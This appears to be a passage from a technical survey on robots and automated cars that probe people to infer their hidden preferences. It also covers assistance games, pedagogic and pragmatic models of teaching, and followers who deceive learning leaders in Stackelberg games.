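Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of driving experience, then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant drove in all four combinations of active or passive car and attentive or distracted driving, in an order that varied between participants. For the attentive drives, the researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions. For the distracted drives, participants played a game on a phone. The researchers recorded the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive.

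Averaged over both cars, the probability given to "attentive" was .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones (F = 3080.3, p < .0001). Because these averages combine the active and passive cars, the evidence for probing is the interaction between car and driver state (F = 1444.8). The active car gave "attentive" a higher probability than the passive car did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted. Follow-up tests found that all four combinations of car and driver state differed from one another (p < .0001).

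In the recorded drives, attentive drivers kept a larger distance than distracted drivers from a car that nudged in or braked, and they tended to slow down at the intersection instead of crossing. The two groups drove much more alike around the passive car, so the extra evidence came from their different reactions to the active one.

F values this large from eight people probably reflect many correlated readings from each drive, since the analysis treated time as a covariate. They are weak evidence of how well the method would work with other drivers. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the passive car had no reason to go near anyone. A car that needs to merge must approach the next lane anyway and would learn something in doing so. The study measured how accurate the car's belief was but did not test whether the car drove better as a result.

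The main limitation for learning preferences is that the two conditions differed in whether participants were looking at a phone, not in what they wanted. The team made the distracted model by adjusting learned weights by hand, so the study shows only that probing can distinguish two reward functions specified beforehand. Estimating an unknown weight on speed or comfort is harder because there are many more possible values, and researchers cannot check the estimate against an instruction they gave the participant.

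*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probing brings out behaviour that human observers can also interpret. Twenty people watched videos of simulated crowds and labelled highlighted figures as aggressive or shy. They were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd contained a probing robot and 63.9% when it contained a passive one. In crowds of five, the scores were 78.8% and 40.9%. In crowds of 10 and 30, the difference was not significant, because people in a dense crowd run into one another often enough to show how they behave. For the same reason, probing is probably most useful on quiet roads.

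### Dual control

Control theorists have studied the underlying problem since 1960 under the name of dual control. A control input has a dual effect if it can change how uncertain the controller will be about something hidden, as well as moving the system. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, class Sadigh's bonus as explicit dual control, because the designer writes a reason to explore into the objective. Their own method is implicit. The robot minimises only its task cost, but it plans over the physical state and its belief together:

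$$V_k(x_k, b_k) = \min_{u_R}\Big\{\ell(x_k, u_R) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}, b_{k+1})\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $V_k$ is the lowest expected cost from step $k$ onwards. A nudge changes the next belief $b_{k+1}$. If a sharper belief would let the car choose a lower-cost plan later, the nudge reduces the expected future cost, and the car nudges if this reduction exceeds the cost of the nudge. If no later decision depends on what the car learns, it has no reason to nudge.

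Since computing an exact solution is intractable, Hu and Fisac approximate it with a scenario tree. Each branch represents one possible hidden state and one possible reaction. Along each branch, the robot's belief changes as it would if the person reacted that way, and the robot can plan a different action for each branch. To keep the tree small, the method stops branching after the first few steps, and after that the robot plans as if it would learn nothing more. The robot carries out the first action and then builds a new tree.

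The branches also change with the robot's planned actions. In a tree with fixed branches, the robot can prepare for several kinds of driver, but its planning doesn't count the benefit of finding out which kind it is facing.

The hidden state can include the model of how the human responds to the robot. At a simulated intersection, the robot was unsure how cooperative the other driver was and what that driver expected it to do. The driver might expect the robot to play its part of a Nash equilibrium, to do what was worst for the driver, or to do what was best for the driver. The driver might also ignore the robot. The same ambiguity arose in the earlier example, where the car could not tell an assertive driver from one who expected the car to back off.

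Hu and Fisac compared the implicit planner with one that had a tuned information bonus and three that did not probe, running each version of each planner 100 times in their highway example. The two planners with a dual effect balanced driving cost and collisions better than the others. The one with the bonus also had few collisions, but its driving costs were consistently higher than the implicit planner's. In one run, the implicit planner approached along the middle of the road, which helped it identify the driver's preferred lane. When the driver changed preference after six seconds, the implicit planner swerved and passed safely, while all three planners that did not probe crashed. In another run, a planner that did not probe stayed stuck for ten seconds behind a driver who was willing to make room, while the implicit planner overtook the same driver within six seconds.

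The tests were simulations, and the same game solver supplied both the drivers' behavior and the robot's model of it. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even in its least cautious version, which was better than the baselines but far too high for a real road. Each planning step took 0.48 seconds on a desktop computer, and about 4 seconds with three people nearby, but the car had to act every 0.2 seconds. The planner's objective also counted only the robot's interests, so it would choose a nudge that frightened the driver if the nudge helped the car enough.

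### Critical decision points

Debasmita Ghose, Oz Gitelson and colleagues, in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, published in September 2026, look for situations in which a person's next move will give away their goal. For each goal $g$ the robot has a bank of plausible policies, meaning rules for how someone with that goal would act. Averaging them gives a distribution $\bar\pi_g$ over the person's next action. The robot then adds up how much these distributions disagree in a state $s$ after history $h$:

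$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,h),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,h)\big)$$

$D$ is any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A state whose $M$ exceeds a threshold is a critical decision point. The robot searches a few moves ahead for actions that advance the task and bring the person to such a point. As printed, the general algorithm picks the future with the lowest weighted sum of task cost and $M$. This would steer the robot away from decision points, so $M$ should have a minus sign in the sum.

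Unlike information gain, $M$ does not depend on what the robot already believes. In the merge, the two kinds of driver differ in their braking probability by 0.7 after a nudge and by 0 if the car keeps its lane, so the nudge scores higher on both measures at first. Once the car is 99% sure that the driver is the yielding kind, the difference is still 0.7, but the information gain has fallen from 0.40 to 0.02 bits. Ghose and colleagues see the fixed measure as an advantage, because a robot that chooses actions based on its own uncertainty may explore too much. However, using $M$ may lead the robot to keep testing for something it already knows.

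In the first experiment, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knew which. Many recipes share their early steps. The robot favors shared steps, which leaves the person with the steps that differ. For example, if the robot fetches the ingredients common to a salad and a stew, the person's next useful step is to put the kale in the bowl or in the pan, which reveals the dish. The robot usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than with the other methods.

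The table gives the number of steps beyond those the recipe required. The recipes averaged 18.7 steps. The last two columns are single demonstrations with a physical robot arm, in which one of the researchers played the human cook.

| Method | Simulation, average | Smoothie | Parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
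| Bayesian Delegation (updates its belief but does not probe) | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The gap between 0.70 and 7.02 supports the idea that a robot can probe by doing useful work without committing to a particular goal, but it does not show that policy disagreement is a better measure than information gain. The winning method also had a term for steps that suit many recipes, while the information-gain robot had a term for steps that suit the most likely one. With only the term for steps that suit many recipes, the robot still predicted the dish well, though it wasted steps. The winning method also measured informativeness in this experiment by how far a sequence of actions would shift a neural network's prediction of the dish, which is close to information gain.

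The second experiment was a competitive game of hide-and-seek. A wheeled robot chased another robot, which secretly followed one of several routes and dodged whenever it saw the seeker. The seeker had computed in advance where the routes diverged. It showed itself to drive the hider towards one of these places, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider sooner than a seeker that explored at random or one that simply closed in. In a laboratory, with a researcher steering the hider, it needed 27 steps on average over 30 trials. The random seeker took 39 steps longer, and the one that closed in took 24 longer. Closing in worked badly because it kept making the hider dodge, which hid the route.

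Both experiments assume that people make no mistakes and never change goals, and that the robot has a list of every possible goal and realistic ways to pursue each one. Such a list is easier to make for dishes or hiding places than for the weights in θ.

### Probes that endanger people

A robot can fetch a spoon to see what a cook does next without harming anyone, but on a road, the most informative manoeuvre is often the one that demands the sharpest reaction. Suppose yielding and assertive drivers are equally common, and a deeper nudge by the car raises the probability that yielding drivers brake from 0.9 to 0.99, while assertive drivers still brake with probability 0.2. The information gain rises from 0.40 to 0.57 bits, but about four in ten drivers still do not brake, and the car has less room to get out of their way.

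In the 2016 study, the collision term in the car's reward protected people. When drivers were distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less in front of them, and stopped or backed up at the intersection. This protection depends on the weight λ and on recognising a distracted driver in time. Sadigh's team listed safe exploration as an open problem.

Hu and Fisac describe three ways to constrain such a planner. A soft constraint, which they used in their simulations, heavily penalizes unsafe states. It is easy to compute but does not guarantee safety. A chance constraint keeps the predicted probability of a collision below a chosen limit, but it is only as reliable as the model making the prediction. Shielding uses a supervisor that overrides the planner with a fallback manoeuvre only when danger is imminent. The shield depends on what both vehicles can physically do, not on what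 the robot believes about the driver, so a wrong belief about the driver's preferences cannot disable it. Its guarantee holds only if outside disturbances are limited.

A shield that often overrides the robot makes its driving jerky and disrupts its probing. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) therefore has the robot anticipate future overrides when it plans. In simulations with recorded human trajectories, this worked better than planning without accounting for the shield. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combines this anticipation with dual control, so that the robot can account for the shield when it decides how to probe. *DualShield* (2026) uses one precomputed safety function both to guide the search for plans and to override unsafe ones. It has so far run only in simulation.

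Safety limits also restrict what the robot can learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that a robot with a safety filter shows people only acceptable behaviour, so a reward model fitted to their responses overrates the behaviour they would reject. Their robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. It shows two movements in simulation and asks which is better, rather than carrying out risky movements to see how someone reacts. It chooses the pair by information gain, as the car does when choosing a nudge.

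### Probes that people resent

The 2016 study did not test whether drivers would accept being probed, but Ji and colleagues examined a related question in a game, after reducing the robot's tendency to interact. Twenty participants each steered a dot through a crowd of other dots, without being told that one of them might be a robot. Afterwards, 80% said that no other dot had behaved unacceptably. This is mildly encouraging, but a dot cutting across another dot doesn't frighten anyone, and people may feel differently once they know that a machine is testing them.

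Resentment also makes a driver's response less informative. Suppose that three in ten yielding drivers take offence at the nudge and hold their speed. The chance that a yielding driver brakes falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the information gain falls from 0.40 to 0.14 bits. A car that doesn't allow for this will also misjudge drivers who don't brake, giving them a 0.11 probability of being "yielding" when the correct figure is 0.32.

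One remedy is to probe less. For a later study with autistic and neurotypical participants, Ji and colleagues reduced the weight on information as contact built up:

$$w_{\text{active}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - m/\tilde m\big)$$

The counter $m$ rises by 2 for each time step the robot spends close to the person and falls by 0.3 for each step it spends further away, so it takes almost seven steps apart to offset one step of closeness. Probing stops when $m$ reaches $\tilde m$. This limits how much probing a person has to tolerate, but the counter measures distance rather than annoyance, so it would not register a person's objection to the very first approach.

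Another remedy is to tell people what the robot is trying to learn. Merker and colleagues had 12 people answer questions about the coffee task, with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about, such as distance from the laptop. With the explanation, the robot learned a significantly better reward, and participants found the questions easier and the workload lower. However, they did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. Many robots in kitchens and workshops could ask questions before they probe, though this wouldn't work with a driver in the next lane, who can't answer questions at high speed.

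### Probes that change the person

The explanations in the coffee study also affected the answers, because the question temporarily changed which preferences the person expressed. Someone who concentrates on distance from the laptop reveals how they feel about the laptop, but not how they would trade that distance against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the explanations helped over the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse.

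A nudge can have a longer-lasting effect if it makes a defensive driver more aggressive. Suppose it permanently turns one in four yielding drivers into assertive ones. After the car nudges and the driver brakes, the probability that the driver was yielding before the nudge is 0.82, but the probability that the driver is still yielding is only 0.61. A car that uses the first probability to decide whether to merge will overestimate the chance that the driver is still yielding, because it ignores the effect of its own nudge.

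The planners described here do not model the robot's effect on the human's hidden state. In Sadigh's model, the hidden state is fixed. In the models of Hu and Fisac and of Palafox and colleagues, it drifts over time, but the robot's actions do not affect the drift. Hu and Fisac list modeling this effect as future work.

Even with that effect in the model, a robot given a bonus for lower entropy can earn it by changing the person. If a nudge were so provocative that it made every driver assertive, the entropy of the car's belief would fall from 1 bit to 0, and the car would receive the largest possible bonus without learning what the driver was like beforehand. Designers can avoid this by rewarding only information about the driver's state before the probe. This removes the reward for making drivers more alike, but the car still needs a separate incentive not to change them.

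## People who know the robot is learning

People who know that a robot is learning from them can choose their actions to influence what it learns. Someone showing a new kitchen robot how to make coffee will probably slow down, open the cupboard with the spare filters and exaggerate the step that people tend to get wrong. A driver who wants a robot car to stay out of the lane may act more stubborn than they are. Both are trying to influence the robot's beliefs while doing the task, which the update rules described so far mostly ignore. Whether this influence helps the robot depends largely on whether it and the person have the same goal.

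### The assistance game

In the assistance game they do want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as

$$M = \langle S, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

A draw from $P_0$ fixes the starting state and θ. The person and the robot both know $P_0$, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both observe the state $s$, choose actions $a_H$ and $a_R$, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, the rule $T$ produces the next state, and the factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's reward, not to copy the person's wants. If someone wants coffee in the morning, the robot should bring them coffee, not want some itself. $R$ has no term for teaching or learning, but the person benefits when the robot understands θ, so it is worthwhile for the person to teach and for the robot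 to learn.

A solution consists of a policy for each player. When two cooperating agents have different private information, finding the best pair of policies can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees the state and all the actions but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update a belief about θ. The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot has the same information as the coordinator, so it holds the same belief. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the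 current state and the robot's belief.

Sadigh and colleagues also turned their game into a POMDP, but they fixed the driver's responses beforehand. Solving this POMDP means choosing the person's policy too, which takes a lot of computation. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules to choose from at each step. The reduction also assumes that the person and the robot can settle on their policies before the game starts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person in this way.

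### Paperclips and staples

Their main example is small enough to solve by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. There is no discounting.

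A person who acts as if alone makes two of whichever item they prefer. If the robot expects this and sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above 1/2, with a mean of 3/4. Since the reward is linear in θ, only the mean matters. The robot expects a reward of 67.5 from making 90 paperclips and 50 from making 50 of each item, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ must be 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

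A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, after which the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9. Making one of each earns only 1, but then the robot makes the mixture and earns 50. The person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. More generally, someone with θ above 1/2 gets $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$ in total by making two paperclips, and $1 + 50 = 51$ by making one of each. Making one of each is therefore better up to $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.55, and by symmetry down to $41/92$, or about 0.45.

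At θ = 1/2, a person acting alone has no reason to prefer any of the three options. The total is 46 if they make two of one item and 51 if they make one of each. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69.0 to about 69.3, because only 11% of people change what they do. This is nearly all of the possible gain, since a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28.

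Even when the robot expects a person to act as if alone, the person can do better by acting differently. Earlier methods for learning from demonstrations would treat this different behaviour as noise or as a sign of a different preference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a larger version, in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot afterwards acts by itself. The demonstrator who acts as if alone goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstrator instead picks the path $\tau$ that maximises

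$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ counts the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the counts the robot would expect from someone with this θ. The weight $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match them. In an example with two rewarding areas, this demonstrator visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations on every measure. It learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be moderately noisy. If it expected no noise, many different values of θ predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which one was right.

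### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

In these simulations the person taught, but the robot still interpreted each action as if nobody were teaching. A robot that expects teaching can learn more from the same action. Linguists call a listener pragmatic when the listener considers why a speaker chose these words over others. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, apply the idea to robots. Their person is pedagogic and chooses actions partly for their effect on the robot's belief $b_R$:

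$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

This is the noisily rational model, except that $Q$ is the total reward the team can expect after this action, including the reward from whatever the robot does once the action has changed its belief. The pragmatic robot uses this formula as its likelihood when it updates its belief.

An action's value to a person depends on how the robot will interpret it, but the robot interprets it by considering which people would find it valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point where these values and interpretations are consistent, and compute it backwards from the last step of the task.

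In one example, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits, whichever kind of robot they are working with. A robot that ignores teaching learns too little from this, and the soup fails. The pragmatic robot infers that somebody who wanted salad would have used the turn to chop spinach, so it switches to soup.

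With four recipes, the simulated teams cooked the right dish this often:

| How rational the person is | Person acts as an expert, robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the simulated people followed exactly the model that the robot used to interpret them. There can also be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person uses a red and a blue button to tell the robot whether to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red to request the red object works, but pressing red to request the blue one also works if both the person and the robot expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but it has no advantage in the equations.

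In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), Woodward, Finn and Hausman let such conventions develop through training. They trained two agents together to collect fruit on a small grid, telling only one of them which fruit counted, and then replaced the informed agent with a person. To prevent the agents from inventing a private code, the researchers let them communicate only through movement. People scored significantly higher with the trained assistant than alone.

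### When the robot is wrong about being taught

A robot usually cannot tell whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for the robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or to assume that they aren't when they are. They call a person literal if the person pursues the reward without trying to teach, and a robot literal if it assumes people do this.

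Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with a probability of 1/2 that it may. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees somebody take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to $0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3$. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

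If the person is a teacher, the literal robot's estimate of 1/3 is too cautious but in the right direction, and more evidence will correct it. But if the person was just walking home, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something it had little reason to believe.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the literal person and robot, $H_1$ the pedagogic person and $R_1$ the robot that expects to be taught. Then

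$$U(R_1, H_0) \le U(R_0, H_0) \le U(R_0, H_1) \le U(R_1, H_1)$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so no other robot does better with a literal person. By assumption, $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ when the robot is $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. The payoff is therefore lowest, or tied for lowest, when the robot wrongly assumes that the person is teaching. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person isn't teaching, the payoff is at least as high as when $H_0$ is paired with $R_0$.

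Milli and Dragan tested this on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Half of them played only for their own points. The other half knew that another person would watch their path, learn from it and earn them a bonus. These participants visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over the same tiles several times. Milli and Dragan checked how often a literal and a pragmatic robot would have inferred the right reward function.

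As the theorem predicts, the worst pairing was the pragmatic robot with people who were not teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. The theorem rules this out for people who fit the pedagogic model, so the participants cannot have fitted it well. The literal model described 30% of the supposed teachers better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

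A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either did alone, but the robot that used it inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan use an artificial dataset to show why this can happen. In it, a first model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as a second does, but assigns a lower probability to the true preferences (0.125 versus 0.148). The second model does better on preferences because it overestimates how often one type of person takes an ambiguous action, and most of the people in the dataset who took that action happened to be of that type.

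This is a serious problem for pragmatic robots, though the experiment has limits. The participants taught another person rather than a robot, gave one demonstration at a time, and never saw what the learner had understood. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, the person acts again after seeing the robot's mistake, and this feedback may make real teaching more consistent. A literal robot seems the safer default until someone tests this with people.

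### An assistant for building houses

Before 2025, most of the assistance games that researchers solved had around ten possible values of θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. A person and an AI assistant work in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Here θ is the blueprint of a house, which only the person sees. Both players gain a point for each correct block they place or wrong block they remove, and lose one for each mistake.

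The assistant needs to know how people behave, so the team compared eight models of the human builder. Models that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions badly and built far too fast. Models that imitated recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The team chose a model that combines imitation with planning. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. The data therefore include any teaching those people did, so the team didn't have to assume in advance that people are literal or pedagogic.

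With a fixed model of the person, the game becomes a POMDP, but a standard trial-and-error algorithm called PPO failed to solve it. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint places mostly wrong blocks at first, so PPO learned to place almost none. Even an improved version built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that PPO had to learn to guess the goal and to act on that guess at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

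AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. In chess, the program knows the rules and can see who has won. In the building game, the future depends on what the person will do and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The network therefore makes four predictions from the history of play:

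- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward will follow from here
- which block belongs at each position in the blueprint
- what the person will do next

The search uses the last two to fill in what the assistant can't observe. In tests with the simulated builder, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the resulting assistant with two that imitate people. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next piece of code. The other had received further training on recordings of the expert assistant.

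| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then four times in random order: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block from the top row, it removed the rest of the row, although, taken literally,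 the person's action meant only that they wanted one block gone.

These results show that an assistant can act usefully on a belief over an enormous number of goals. They provide less evidence about teaching, because the simulated builder was fixed during training and never learned how this assistant interpreted its actions. Real participants could learn this, but each had only one session with the assistant.

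### How fast a pair can learn to cooperate

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant against a model of the person. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study what a person and an assistant can achieve if they start with no shared conventions and both learn as they play. The game lasts $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The preference can change between rounds, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

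They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve this for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

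The fraction comes from a limit on how much the person can convey. If the person has $k$ actions, the assistant can attach one response to each, so the pair can use at most $k$ responses. They want to choose these so that as many preferences as possible get a good one. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. Each further response helps less than the one before, because many preferences already have a good one, and these diminishing returns let an efficient algorithm reach 63% of the optimum. For any larger fraction α, no efficient algorithm can keep regret low in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

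The pair also has to coordinate. In the proposed scheme, the person works out a joint plan from past preferences and plays their half of it. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each of the person's actions to learn the best reply to it. The assistant has to catch up every time the person switches plans, so the person should switch rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. Regret then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree beforehand on a codebook of action sequences that signal new plans, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate. Halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds without a codebook, and about four times as many with one.

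Two assumptions make these results hard to apply to a household robot. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after each round, whereas a robot often cannot tell how satisfied somebody is. The second is that the person also follows an algorithm. People stick with conventions that work, so the requirement that they switch rarely may be easy to meet, but nobody will compute a joint plan over all past preferences.

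The guarantee also fails if later preferences may depend on earlier play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has two possible actions, and the reward is 1 whenever the assistant identifies the preference. In every round, there is at least one preference that the assistant will identify with probability at most 1/2. If the next preference is always that one, the pair averages at most 1/2, while the best fixed pair in hindsight averages at least 2/3. The shortfall is therefore at least 1/6 per round, however many rounds they play. With five or more preferences and one fewer action than preferences, the same argument shows that even the 63% target is out of reach, since 63% of 4/5 is slightly more than 1/2. Preferences that shift for ordinary reasons, such as the robot's help changing what someone enjoys doing, would rarely be this unfavorable, but the theorems no longer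 cover them.

### When the person wants something else

On a road the shared reward is gone, though the other driver may still want the car to understand them. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, model an agent that knows its own intent and plans over how others will learn about it. Its cost is

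$$\rho_1\, c_{\text{task}} + \rho_2\, \lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the others' estimate and $\theta^*$ the truth. With $\rho_2 > 0$ the agent values being understood for its own sake. With $\rho_2 = 0$ it changes the others' estimate only when this helps with its own task. A merging driver might accelerate early, for example, so that others make room. Nothing in that second objective requires the estimate to be correct, however, and the observers in the model take every action at face value.

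In the one-dimensional merge, the driver has a strong incentive to mislead such an observer. The driver has $c = 0.5$, and the car, 0.3 of the way in, is estimating $c$. It will merge fully only if its estimate is above 0.2. A full merge would leave the driver worse off by 0.375 per step than having the lane to themselves. If the driver honestly slows to 0.85, the car gets $c$ right, but if the driver holds a speed of 1, the car infers $c = 0$, as before, and stays out. Holding speed leaves the driver worse off by only $\tfrac12 (0.15)^2 \approx 0.011$ per step.

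The earlier driver held speed to push the car back at once. This driver would hold speed even if the car didn't move for several seconds, because the car's estimate will determine what it does next. How long the driver has to keep pretending depends on the car's prior. With the wide prior from before, two observations bring the estimate below 0.2, and the driver loses a total of 0.02. With the narrow prior, it takes 17 observations and the driver loses 0.19. A car that adapts quickly to each driver is therefore easier to fool. If the car relied on one estimate for the whole population, a single driver could barely shift that estimate and would have little reason to try.

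Small feints are cheap for a general reason. At the driver's best speed the reward is at a peak, so a deviation of $\delta$ costs only $\tfrac12 \delta^2$, while it moves the car's estimate in proportion to $\delta$. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a repeated game with this structure. A leader announces how it will learn a follower's hidden type from noisy observations, and the follower may depart from the best response to influence the estimate. If the follower's total squared deviation over $T$ rounds costs at most $C_T$, the leader's worst-case regret grows as

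$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}$$

With an honest follower, regret grows only logarithmically, so the loss per round shrinks toward zero. If the follower deviates by a constant amount in every round, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, and the loss per round doesn't shrink to zero. No learning rule can do better than this rate. The proof shows that if a rule distinguishes two similar types well, a follower of one type can copy the other and receive the treatment reserved for it. A simple running average achieves the rate, even if the leader doesn't know how much manipulation to expect.

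### How much a follower can gain

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study how far a follower can deceive a leader who learns by watching his best responses. In their example, the leader earns 1 if both play their first action, and nothing otherwise. The follower's second action is a safe option that earns him $\alpha$ whatever she does. His first action earns him 1 if she plays her second and 0 if she plays her first. To keep him from taking the safe option, she plays her second action with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. But if he behaves as though the safe option were worth 1, she must always play her second action to keep him from taking it. He then gets 1 and she gets nothing.

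A follower can provably compute the most profitable set of fake payoffs in polynomial time. If the leader sees only the follower's responses, the follower can steer her to any outcome that gives her at least the payoff she could guarantee herself however he responded. In the merge, the car can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by not merging, and the driver who holds speed keeps the car's payoff at 0.

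The leader can defend herself by changing how she uses what she learns. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who patrols two conservation areas against a poacher. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who finds area 1 especially lucrative, or type B, who values both equally. The ranger's best plan against type A is to spend three quarters of her time in area 1, which leaves him with nothing. Her best plan against type B is to split her time evenly. If a type-A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger splits her time evenly, so his expected payoff is 1 and her average payoff falls to 0.

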